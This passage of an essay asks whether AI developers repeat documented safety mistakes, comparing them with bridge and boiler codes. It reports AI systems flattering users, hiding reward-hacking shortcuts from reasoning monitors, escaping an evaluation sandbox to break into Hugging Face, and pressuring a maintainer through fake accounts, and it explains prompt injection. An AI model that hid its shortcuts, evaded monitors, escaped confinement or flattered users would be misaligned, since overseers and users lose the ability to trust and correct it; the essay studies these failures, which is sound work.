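A database distinguishes commands from values, so a prepared statement can keep them apart. A language model receives a single sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process separates the developer's fragments from the candidate's. Developers can put markers around outside text, train the model to prioritize their own instructions, or filter for attacks. These measures make the model less likely to follow the wrong text, whereas a prepared statement makes it impossible for a value to become a command. Filters for known phrases are particularly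 weak, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

David C has noticed that many of the people who misunderstand prompt injection have experience in web security. They know the old lesson well but apply it where it doesn't hold, much as Moisseiff did with his experience of suspension bridges. Veterans would help an AI company less than one might hope if they told newcomers that prompt injection was SQL injection again and that somebody would soon sell a product to stop it.

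He recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing authority the attacker lacks. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he considers language models inherently confusable. Developers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what a successful one can do. One rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads email from strangers would have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't use. Conventional software has to enforce this limit, because an attacker might get the model to ignore it.

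Part of the old remedy may still help at the level of the whole system. David C points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on preventing the attack through design. Their system writes its plan from the user's request before it reads any outside text. An email can then supply a value, such as the date of a meeting, but can't add a step to the plan, which works like the prepared command with the date filling a question mark. The protection is less complete than in a database, since an attacker may still trick the model into extracting the wrong date. The design also limits what the system can do, because some tasks require reading a message before deciding on the next step.

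The NCSC worries most that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection by building language models into most of their applications first and dealing with the attacks later. HackerOne, which runs programmes in which researchers report flaws to its customers, said in 2025 that valid reports of prompt injection had risen by 540% in a year. Over the same period, the number of customer programmes that covered AI rose by 270%. Reports per programme therefore grew by only about 70%, and some of that increase may have come from researchers looking harder.

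Prompt injection is therefore partly an unsolved problem, and a developer whose model follows a hidden instruction hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. But giving broad powers to an agent that reads untrusted text repeats a mistake with a known remedy. That remedy is much harder to adopt than the one for SQL injection because it limits what the product can do. A prepared statement takes about as long to write as an unsafe query, and visitors to the site never notice it. An email assistant that loses its permission to send messages whenever it reads one from a stranger can't reply to new customers, so a company may leave the permission on even if its developers understand the danger.

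## Whether AI developers have repeated known mistakes

Prompt injection is a poor test of whether AI developers forget their lessons, because nobody has a complete remedy for it yet. Four other failures are better tests, because in each case someone had recorded the danger before a developer ran into it, and at least a partial remedy existed. It is again hard to establish what the people involved knew, and most of the evidence about that comes from the developers' own explanations.

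### Penalising written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have a second model read it, to catch shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to repair a broken program might make the program return whatever the tests expect. A developer who sees such a plan in the reasoning will be tempted to penalize the model for it. But that penalty can train the model either to repair the program properly or to take the shortcut without writing about it.

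The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published a version of this argument in 2022, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. OpenAI staff were discussing the problem by 2023, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there at the time. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published experiments that confirmed it. At first, penalising suspicious reasoning made their model more capable, and it took no more shortcuts than before. With further training, the model wrote innocent-looking reasoning and took shortcuts it never mentioned, so the monitor missed them. A developer who tries the penalty only briefly may therefore conclude that it works.

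The researchers advised against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. A simple way to avoid penalizing the reasoning directly is to score what the model does and keep its reasoning away from whatever calculates the score. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish noted at the time that Anthropic had said it followed the same policy.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring code in about 8% of the training attempts for Claude Mythos Preview. The tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had changed the models' reasoning, but thought it might have improved their ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing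 things down.

It wasn't Anthropic's first such incident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two others ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning the model's written reasoning). A separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also scored the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this.

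Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, praised OpenAI in the same article for seemingly preventing the mistake. OpenAI then built an automatic detector, ran it on past training and found that it had made the mistake too. Models acting as graders had been able to read the reasoning during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed. But the review describes a kind of damage that OpenAI's measurements could have missed. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one attempt out of a thousand, and the grader marked it down only then, the model might stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning on everything else stayed as informative as before. Redwood put the chance that the training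 had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

Google has published the clearest measurement of the harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the fault, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The faulty run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

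To combine these figures, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning and 126 over the same number of tasks at the end. It would have mentioned 89 at first and 80 later. Someone who relied on its reasoning would have thought the problem was slowly improving, while unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 11 to 46.

The lesson was on record, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the remedy before most of these incidents, so the companies' technical errors were slips. We know less about the individuals who set up the training tasks. Redwood guesses, and says it is speculating wildly, that many groups at Anthropic built tasks in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. If some of those engineers had never heard of the rule, then among them the lesson had been forgotten, even though it was in their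 company's policy. The error with Opus 4 was not a slip, because Anthropic had not yet adopted the rule, and some of that model's training may have come before OpenAI's warning.

Redwood also estimates that a few hours' work would have revealed the larger error. If 8% of samples contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, someone who reads 100 random samples has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing none of it. The same check would have missed the smaller error about 99% of the time. It would also have failed if the reader didn't know that the reasoning shouldn't be there.

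Part of the problem remains unsolved, because training can affect a model's reasoning even if the developer never scores it. The developer may read the reasoning to find faulty training tasks and repair only the faults mentioned there, which leaves the unmentioned shortcuts in place. Training on answers can also change how a model reasons, and new models often learn from text that older, affected models produced. Redwood thinks these effects may matter more than the small amounts of accidental scoring at OpenAI.

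### Models that flatter their users

Researchers documented models' flattery of users, which they call sycophancy, well before it embarrassed AI developers. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a short description of a user and then asked a question on which that user would have an opinion. On questions about philosophy and about language research, more than 90% of the largest models' answers matched the one the user would favour. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a reason for this behaviour, which is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't.

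On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon shared conversations in which the updated model praised terrible business plans and supported people's decisions to stop taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said in early May that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It thought this had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Anyone who had read Sharma and colleagues could have predicted that risk. The model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, and it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

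People at OpenAI still knew the lesson. The company's published rules for model behaviour prohibited sycophancy, and it acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But its procedure for approving a release did not take that risk into account. Kletz had seen knowledge go unused in a similar way at ICI.

No complete remedy for flattery exists, because a company that trains on people's opinions will reward some of it, but OpenAI could have measured it. Perez and colleagues had published their test questions more than two years earlier, and a poor result would have given the uneasy testers a number to weigh against the encouraging ones. Without one, they were in much the same position as the engineers who thought the Tacoma Narrows Bridge looked too slender. OpenAI heard their warning and overrode it, so this is partly a case of an overridden lesson, although the testers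 had not identified the problem as flattery.

Developers will probably still be tempted to override it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth, which is hard to distinguish from flattery when the only evidence is a thumbs-up rating.

### Agents that left their tests

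Computer scientists have written about confining untrusted programs since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. In a famous case in 1988, a Cornell student released an experimental program onto the internet instead of confining it, and it disabled thousands of computers. Security researchers now routinely study dangerous software on machines with no connection to real outside systems. OpenAI also had a small warning from its own o1 model. In September 2024 it reported that the model, given a security exercise that had failed to start properly, had used a misconfigured part of the test system to get the answer.

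In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

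The same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police.

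These incidents had different causes. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but the isolation failed. Barkett and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report, write that the agents combined several security flaws to get out. This failure is closest to a slip, but of a kind that becomes more likely as models improve, because an agent with an expert's knowledge of security may search its test environment for weaknesses, which an ordinary program won't do. A physically disconnected machine would still have held the agents, but large models run in data centres on thousands of connected processors, and disconnecting those is expensive.

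The institute, by contrast, ran its test with internet access on and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks off. Its security specialists almost certainly knew the rule about isolation. There are defensible reasons to relax it. Some abilities show up only when an agent works with real websites, and a model in an artificial environment may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If the staff weighed these reasons against the danger, they knowingly set the lesson aside. After finding the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that it could have isolated them all along.

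Anthropic looked for a cause of the institute's incident in Mythos 5's training. It could not identify a single root cause for what it called the model's biased reasoning, but found that this model did unusually badly on tests of recklessness and that such reasoning had become less common in its models over time. Those findings may help make later models safer, but they don't explain why a model under test could reach a stranger's software project. Instructions would also have been a poor substitute for isolation. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unconnected person, the model attacked just as often.

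### Offensive chatbots, from Tay to Grok

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter in the style of a teenager. Users discovered that it would repeat what they told it to, and some organised to make it post racist abuse. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote two days later that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one.

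The success of XiaoIce, an earlier chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China, had encouraged Microsoft. But the company was relying on a record from a very different setting, as Boeing later did with the refuelling tanker. Tay's failure mostly revealed a problem that developers had not known about. Afterwards, they had it on record that some people will try to make a chatbot offensive if the public can influence what it posts. The remedies were to test the chatbot with attacks before release, filter what it says, and stop it from imitating its users.

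Not every developer applied these lessons. In January 2021 the South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda after about three weeks because of its remarks about minorities. By 2025 the large AI companies had become fairly good at keeping their chatbots from producing racist abuse unprompted, so it was clear by then that the remedy worked.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler in public replies on X, formerly Twitter. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model, not the model itself. It said that for 16 hours outdated code had made Grok too responsive to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The code included instructions to match the tone of a post and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

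xAI's explanation describes a slip, in which old instructions came back by accident. That may be accurate as far as it goes. But somebody had once written those instructions on purpose, and xAI advertised Grok as a chatbot that would say what others wouldn't. An overridden lesson therefore lay behind the slip. The company had also had a recent warning. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the instructions, and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later, another change to its instructions reached the public.

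Ignorance is the least likely explanation, because Tay is one of the best-known chatbot failures and it happened on the same social network.

### Organisations rather than memory

None of these cases is a clear example of people repeating a mistake because those who understood it had left. Two papers from 2026 offer explanations that depend less on memory.

Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and shift responsibility onto operators and users. One of their examples of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test that showed the bank would be in trouble if interest rates rose, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the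 bank had to sell bonds at a loss and collapsed.

Several of the six match the AI cases. If xAI's account is correct, Grok was an acceptable model in an unsafe system. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal resembles a measure that Kroll and colleagues describe, in which a medical program used the cost of patients' past care to judge how ill they were. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure had introduced it. OpenAI was likewise worried about flattery when it chose a measure that rewards flattery.

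The pattern of discouraging bad news fits AI developers less well, at least in the cases involving written reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Kroll and colleagues might reply that we hear only about the bad news companies decide to release.

"Unlearned" is an awkward word for what Kroll and colleagues describe, because it covers both people who never learned a lesson and people who learned it and did nothing. A course might help the first group, but the second needs something that changes the decision. The paper gives a good example from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an error budget, an amount of downtime that managers agree in advance to tolerate. When a service has used up its budget, the engineers delay new features. Managers can still overrule them, but then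 face an awkward investigation. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders commit themselves before they know which product will be late. OpenAI might have held back the GPT-4o update if it had agreed on a limit for flattery beforehand, though it would first have needed a way to measure flattery.

The paper acknowledges that its list of lessons is not exhaustive. It also leaves open whether established methods of safety analysis will work for AI, since engineers usually specify a conventional system's behaviour in advance, while a model's behaviour comes largely from examples. It adds that all research on preventing accidents is difficult because, although an accident proves that something was wrong, a year without one doesn't prove that everything was right.

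Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance to AI companies more directly. They describe four mechanisms and argue that all four are at work:

- Production pressure: competition between companies, and between the United States and China, means that people who want to delay a release have to prove it is dangerous.
- False assurance from past success: each model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next.
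- Structural secrecy: safety staff and product staff work in separate groups, so a warning may never reach the person who approves the release.
- Weakening of independent oversight: companies write their own safety policies, carry out their own tests and decide for themselves whether they have passed.

NASA had mature procedures before it drifted away from them, and Boeing had fifty years of experience with the 737. None of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old. Barkett and colleagues call them "adolescent institutions" that have all four problems at once and work on systems that are harder to understand.

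The mechanisms are plausible, but the four AI cases support them unevenly. Structural secrecy may well explain why a release team at OpenAI had no test for something its colleagues were studying. Normalization of deviance, in Vaughan's sense, requires people to accept a departure they know about, as NASA's engineers did with the damaged O-rings. The written-reasoning errors don't fit that description, because the larger error at Anthropic went unnoticed through the training of three models. The agents' escapes are a better candidate, since OpenAI knew in 2024 that a model had got round a faulty test, but showing normalization would require evidence that its staff had begun to regard such behaviour as ordinary.

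Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap. They cannot offer conclusive evidence, they write, because the full record of such a process usually becomes available only after a disaster. Safety researchers have resigned in protest and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both facts are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. The erosion of a rubber ring is much easier to measure than the decline of a model's behaviour. AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues accept that their paper is too simple in treating companies and governments as much the same.

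They propose distinguishing learning from normalization by collecting every version of the companies' safety policies and recording when each rule became stricter or looser. If the changes follow new findings about safety, the companies are probably learning, but if they follow competitors' releases, normalization is more likely. Researchers would need to interpret the timing carefully, because a rival's new model and a new finding about its dangers often arrive in the same month.

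For now, outsiders must rely mostly on the companies' own statements. When Redwood reviewed OpenAI's account of the graders, it found the account reasonable if one trusted OpenAI to have left out nothing important, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed that the company had chosen its evidence to reassure people. The account of xAI's outdated code and most of the verdicts above also depend on trusting the company involved.

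### Is it too early to tell?

Most of the people who learned AI's safety lessons are still working, so Kletz's mechanism has hardly had time to operate. It took nearly ninety years for bridge designers to stop accounting for the danger from wind. Anthropic disclosed its larger error only 13 months after OpenAI published its warning. After that time, about 40% of employees at a company that doubles in size and loses 15% of its staff every year would still remember the warning first-hand. We could not expect to see the effects of retirement this soon, so their absence isn't reassuring.

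The objection is also a reason to doubt that veterans will be enough. These failures happened while most of the people who had done the original research were still in the field, and in some cases at the same company. If developers repeat mistakes while the veterans are still there, they will probably keep doing so after the veterans leave.

Web security shows that newcomers can miss a lesson long before the people who learned it retire. In AI, the newcomers include AI systems themselves. Redwood worries that as these systems take over more of the development work, they will miss errors like the exposed reasoning because they mainly optimize for whatever someone might check. The evidence for this forecast is mixed so far. OpenAI's engineers overlooked their error until they built an automatic scan to look for it.

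### Lessons that should lapse

Some forgetting is useful, because precautions take time and some stop being needed. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone can now download far more capable models, so a developer who still treated GPT-2 as too dangerous to publish would be wasting effort.

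Kroll and colleagues think developers are too quick to use this argument. They think the belief that machine learning is an entirely new kind of software has led many developers to abandon ordinary engineering habits, such as writing down what a system must do before building it. They reply that traditional software also behaves in surprising ways, and that the causes of disasters lie largely in organisations, which AI has not changed as much. Their reply is persuasive about deadlines and incentives, but less so about technical rules, because even they don't know how much of that knowledge will carry over.

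It can be hard to decide whether a technical lesson is out of date. Tay showed why strangers shouldn't be able to set a chatbot's tone, and that reason still applied to Grok, which read the posts it was replying to and had instructions to match their tone. But many people remember Tay as a chatbot that learned racism from its users, and developers could reasonably say that this version of the lesson no longer applies, because a modern model doesn't normally retrain itself during a conversation.

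The rule against scoring written reasoning could become obsolete in the same way. Kokotajlo expects that with much more training, models' reasoning may turn into a private language that people can't read, or that developers will find it more efficient to let models reason without words. Developers would then have no readable text to protect, but they would still need some way to detect misbehaviour, perhaps by examining the numbers inside the model. Training a model to look good on that examination would make the examination unreliable too, and an engineer who had learned only the rule about written reasoning could repeat the mistake while following it.

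## Codes and standards

A design code is a set of written technical rules that a design must meet, usually because a law or contract requires it. An engineer who follows the code may avoid repeating a past accident even if she has never heard of it. The steel box girders that fell in 1970 show how a collapse leads to such rules, and how long that takes.

### Box girders: from collapse to national standard

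In November 1970, five months after the collapse at Milford Haven, the British government announced a committee to examine how engineers designed and erected large box-girder bridges, according to Hansard (1970), the parliamentary record. The physicist Alec Merrison chaired it. By early July 1971, the minister responsible had an interim report with rules for checking existing designs. Hansard (1971) records that he partly closed 42 bridges and delayed construction of 61 others, though he thought the risk to bridges already in use was slight.

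The committee had to replace more than a few formulae. *Merrison Revolutionised Design after 1970 UK Box Girder Collapses* (2018), a conference paper, explains that designers in the 1960s often used old codes for these bridges without reviewing whether the codes suited such large and slender structures. Sibly and Walker found the same mistake in earlier collapses, except that here the outgrown method was in an official code.

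By January 1972, engineers had strengthened several bridges to meet the new rules, adding steel that weighed up to 61½% as much as the original material, and at least 27 of the 31 box-girder bridges under construction in England needed some strengthening (Hansard, 1972). Bridges already in use did better. By March, engineers had checked 35 of the 51 that had traffic restrictions. Twenty already met the rules, and the other 15 needed work.

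The checks had therefore caused unnecessary traffic jams at more than half of the bridges, though nobody could have known beforehand which ones. Members of Parliament complained. One said that research at Imperial College made the checks look largely a waste of time, and the government replied that the college itself supported the rules. Another blamed the delays for congestion in Bristol, and the minister answered that this was "proper caution" (Hansard).

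The committee's final report, *Inquiry into the basis of design and method of erection* (1973), contained a full set of design rules. According to a library's list of its contents, one part of the rules set out the basis for them and for designing special structures that they did not cover, so a designer could look up why a rule existed and what to do where it stopped applying. In 1982 a national standard for steel bridges, BS 5400 Part 3, took over from these interim rules. The Highways Agency's *Design of Steel Bridges* (1991) lists them among the documents that the standard replaced on government roads. Emergency rules had come 13 months after the first collapse, and the permanent standard came 12 years after it.

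According to Firth, the committee also recommended that independent engineers check both the permanent design of a bridge and the contractor's method of erecting it. It wanted clear responsibilities and enough qualified supervisors on site. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) sets out the procedure that grew from this. Before detailed design begins, the designer must get agreement in principle on the type of bridge, the materials and the methods of analysis. A checker then reviews the finished design, and nobody may build it until the authority has certificates confirming that it matches what was agreed.

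A designer who wants to do something the standards don't allow or cover must apply for a "departure" and justify it. This addresses Sibly and Walker's problem, because someone outside the design team has to consider whether an accepted method suits the particular bridge. It can still fail if the checker was taught the same method and misses the same flaw. Merrison said that no amount of code-writing could guarantee against "stupidity, carelessness or incompetence", though one could do a great deal to discourage them.

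### Do codes prevent accidents?

Engineers often cite the code for steam boilers as one that saved lives. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), typical pressures in American engines rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after ASME began in 1880. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and caused a public outcry. The federal government was reluctant to regulate industry, so engineers wrote the rules themselves. ASME published its first boiler code in 1915, and many states later wrote it into law.

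It is hard to estimate how many explosions the code prevented. The National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, counted 2,087 incidents in North America in 1996. That figure isn't directly comparable with the count of about 200 explosions a year in the 1880s, because it includes other pressure vessels and failures that were far from catastrophic.

Economists have better figures for an earlier law on steamboats. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* compares explosions and deaths with steamboat traffic. A federal law of 1852 reduced explosions dramatically at first, whereas one of 1838 did not. But boilers had been getting safer per passenger mile since the beginning, and the government's research into boilers may have helped more than its rules. Anyone who only counted explosions before and after 1852 would have credited the law with some of an improvement already under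 way.

Florida's building code is a better test, because houses built before and after it have been through the same storms. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. Florida replaced its local codes with a strict statewide one, which took effect in 2002. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used insurance data from 2001 to 2010 to compare wind losses in houses built before and after the change.

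In an article for the International Code Council, which publishes model building codes, the researchers report that the newer houses suffered 53% less damage and were less likely to produce a claim. Together these effects reduced losses by 72%. If the two effects multiply, the newer houses were about 40% less likely to produce a claim. The researchers estimated that the code saved $6 for every $1 it added to building costs, and paid for itself in about eight years.

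A house built after 2002 also has a newer roof, so some of the difference may be due to the roof's age. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, federal researchers compared old houses that had new roofs with neighbouring old houses that had old roofs, and the new roofs survived better. The Miami Herald also quotes a safety campaigner who said that some houses from the 1970s did better than some built under the new code, because their owners had sealed the roof deck at little cost. But roofs alone don't explain how well the newer houses stood up. IBHS's *Building Performance in SW Florida during Hurricane Ian*, from a research institute funded by insurers, examined 455 single-family houses that met the modern code and found no structural wind damage in any of them, despite gusts of 150 to 160 miles per hour.

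The code's main limitation was that it applied only to new construction. When Hurricane Michael hit Mexico Beach in 2018, most of the town's houses were older than the code, and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, describes a vast difference in performance between the older and newer houses. Britain had made engineers strengthen existing bridges. That was feasible for a few dozen, most of them publicly owned, but would have been much harder for millions of private houses.

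### How codes fail

Engineers are more likely to use a code outside its limits if it omits the reasons for its rules. They did this with the old British codes and with Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Even a good procedure can omit its reasons. The 2025 edition of the British approval procedure begins with the box-girder collapses and the changes that followed. The introduction to an earlier edition, the Highways Agency's *Technical Approval of Highway Structures* (2002), requires independent checks without mentioning any collapse. An engineer who learned the procedure from that introduction would have known the checks were compulsory but might have thought they were ordinary paperwork.

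Codes can also become weaker in quiet years. The 2018 conference paper argues that the national standard "over simplified" Merrison's rules, as did the European standard that followed, and urges engineers planning very large structures to go back to the original research. This is one specialist's judgement, but the national standard certainly had weak points. In 1991 the government warned that the standard's formulae for a concentrated load on the side plates of a girder were "known to give unsafe results in some cases". Simplification may not have caused that fault. There was also a good reason to simplify, since a complex rule that engineers keep misapplying is no safer than a cruder one they can follow. The minister had told Parliament in 1971 that the rules were complex and that engineers would need time to master them.

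Politicians can weaken a code more deliberately. *Building for Disaster* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done) says that momentum for stronger building codes "ebbs as memories fade" of what a hurricane can do. In 2023, five years after Hurricane Florence, North Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto and blocked most changes to the state's residential code until 2031. Home builders had argued that new requirements would make houses less affordable. That is a real cost, and the legislators had heard the arguments on both sides, so they seem to have knowingly set the lesson aside rather than forgotten it.

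Hurricane Andrew revealed the third kind of failure, poor enforcement of the code. South Florida had one of the country's stricter codes in 1992, but builders had ignored parts of it and inspectors had let them. The International Code Council's *Florida Building Code Story* attributes $4 billion of the insured losses, about a quarter of the total, to poor enforcement in the Miami area. It also estimates that good enforcement reduces losses by a further 15–25%. The council has an interest in showing that codes work, but Wharton (2019), which summarises the university's own research, supports the general point. The researchers used an insurance industry rating of how well each local authority applies its code, and found that strong, well-enforced local codes reduced losses beyond the effect of the statewide code.

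### The codes that AI developers follow

By late 2026, AI developers had several codes to follow, but most were voluntary. The codes mainly described how a company should manage risk and contained few technical rules for building a model.

The European Union's AI Act places some broad, binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act with fines since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

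The code's safety chapter opens with the principles behind it, but these give only general reasons for its measures. It requires developers to assess four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. It also requires them to write their own safety frameworks and to log how and why they change them. None of its measures is tied to a particular accident the way the British bridge checks are tied to Milford Haven.

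ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is even more general. Committees of national standards bodies wrote it, and outside auditors can certify a company that follows it. The company must have a policy on AI, assess risks, assign responsibilities and review its own performance. These requirements apply both to a hospital that buys a chatbot and to a company that trains one, so they can't be very specific. A developer could meet them all and still let its scoring program read a model's reasoning, because the standard has no rule about that.

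The large developers' frameworks are more specific. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described dangerous abilities a future model might have, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company should have in place by then. The companies give their reasons at some length. But the frameworks mostly concern disasters that haven't happened, so hardly any clause could come from a past failure, whereas bridge and boiler codes developed in response to failures. Writing rules in advance is sensible when the first disaster might kill millions of people, but nobody has been able to check most of these rules against an accident.

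OpenAI's response to the flattering GPT-4o update is closer to the older kind of rule. In May 2025 the company said it would add tests for flattery to its release checks and would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release. A recorded failure led to a specific rule, and anybody can look up the reason for it, but OpenAI can drop the rule whenever it likes.

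Companies have already revised more important commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it gave up that unconditional promise, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards. OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

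Anthropic's argument describes competition reasonably well, and the company published the change and the reason for it, unlike Boeing, which kept its assumptions about pilots in internal memos. But a competitor's behaviour doesn't make a model less dangerous. A British bridge designer who wants to depart from a standard must persuade an authority that doesn't employ him, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI needed only internal approval for their departures. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a justification when they make a material change to their frameworks, but it doesn't require the justification to be good.

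The newest code is still unfinished. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to judge what they require or whether they include the reasons for their rules. The accord also covers protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This provision may be a response to July's break-in at Hugging Face. If so, it would be the clearest case of an AI commitment that came from a specific failure.

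| Code | Who writes it | Who can weaken it | Does it give reasons? | Does any clause come from a specific failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, for the Commission | The Commission, through revision or lax enforcement | Yes, as general principles | None named |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of national standards bodies | The same committees | Some, in its guidance | None named |
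| Company frameworks | Each company | The same company | Yes, often in detail | Rarely, though OpenAI's separate release checks now cover flattery |
| White House Accord controls | Not yet published | The government, or any company that withdraws | Not yet known | Possibly, on access to other systems |

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". That description is fair for now, but ASME's boiler code also began as the work of private engineers when the government didn't want to regulate, and it later became law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. The boiler code had the advantage that engineers could specify exactly how thick a steel plate should be. A binding promise to have internal controls would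 achieve much less if each company could decide what counts as a control.

### Is it too early for binding detail?

Many people in the industry object that detailed rules for AI would be out of date before they took effect. Britain's permanent standard for steel bridges came 12 years after the first collapse, while developers often replace a leading AI model within a year. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that may become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Outdated rules can also do harm, as the old British bridge codes did.

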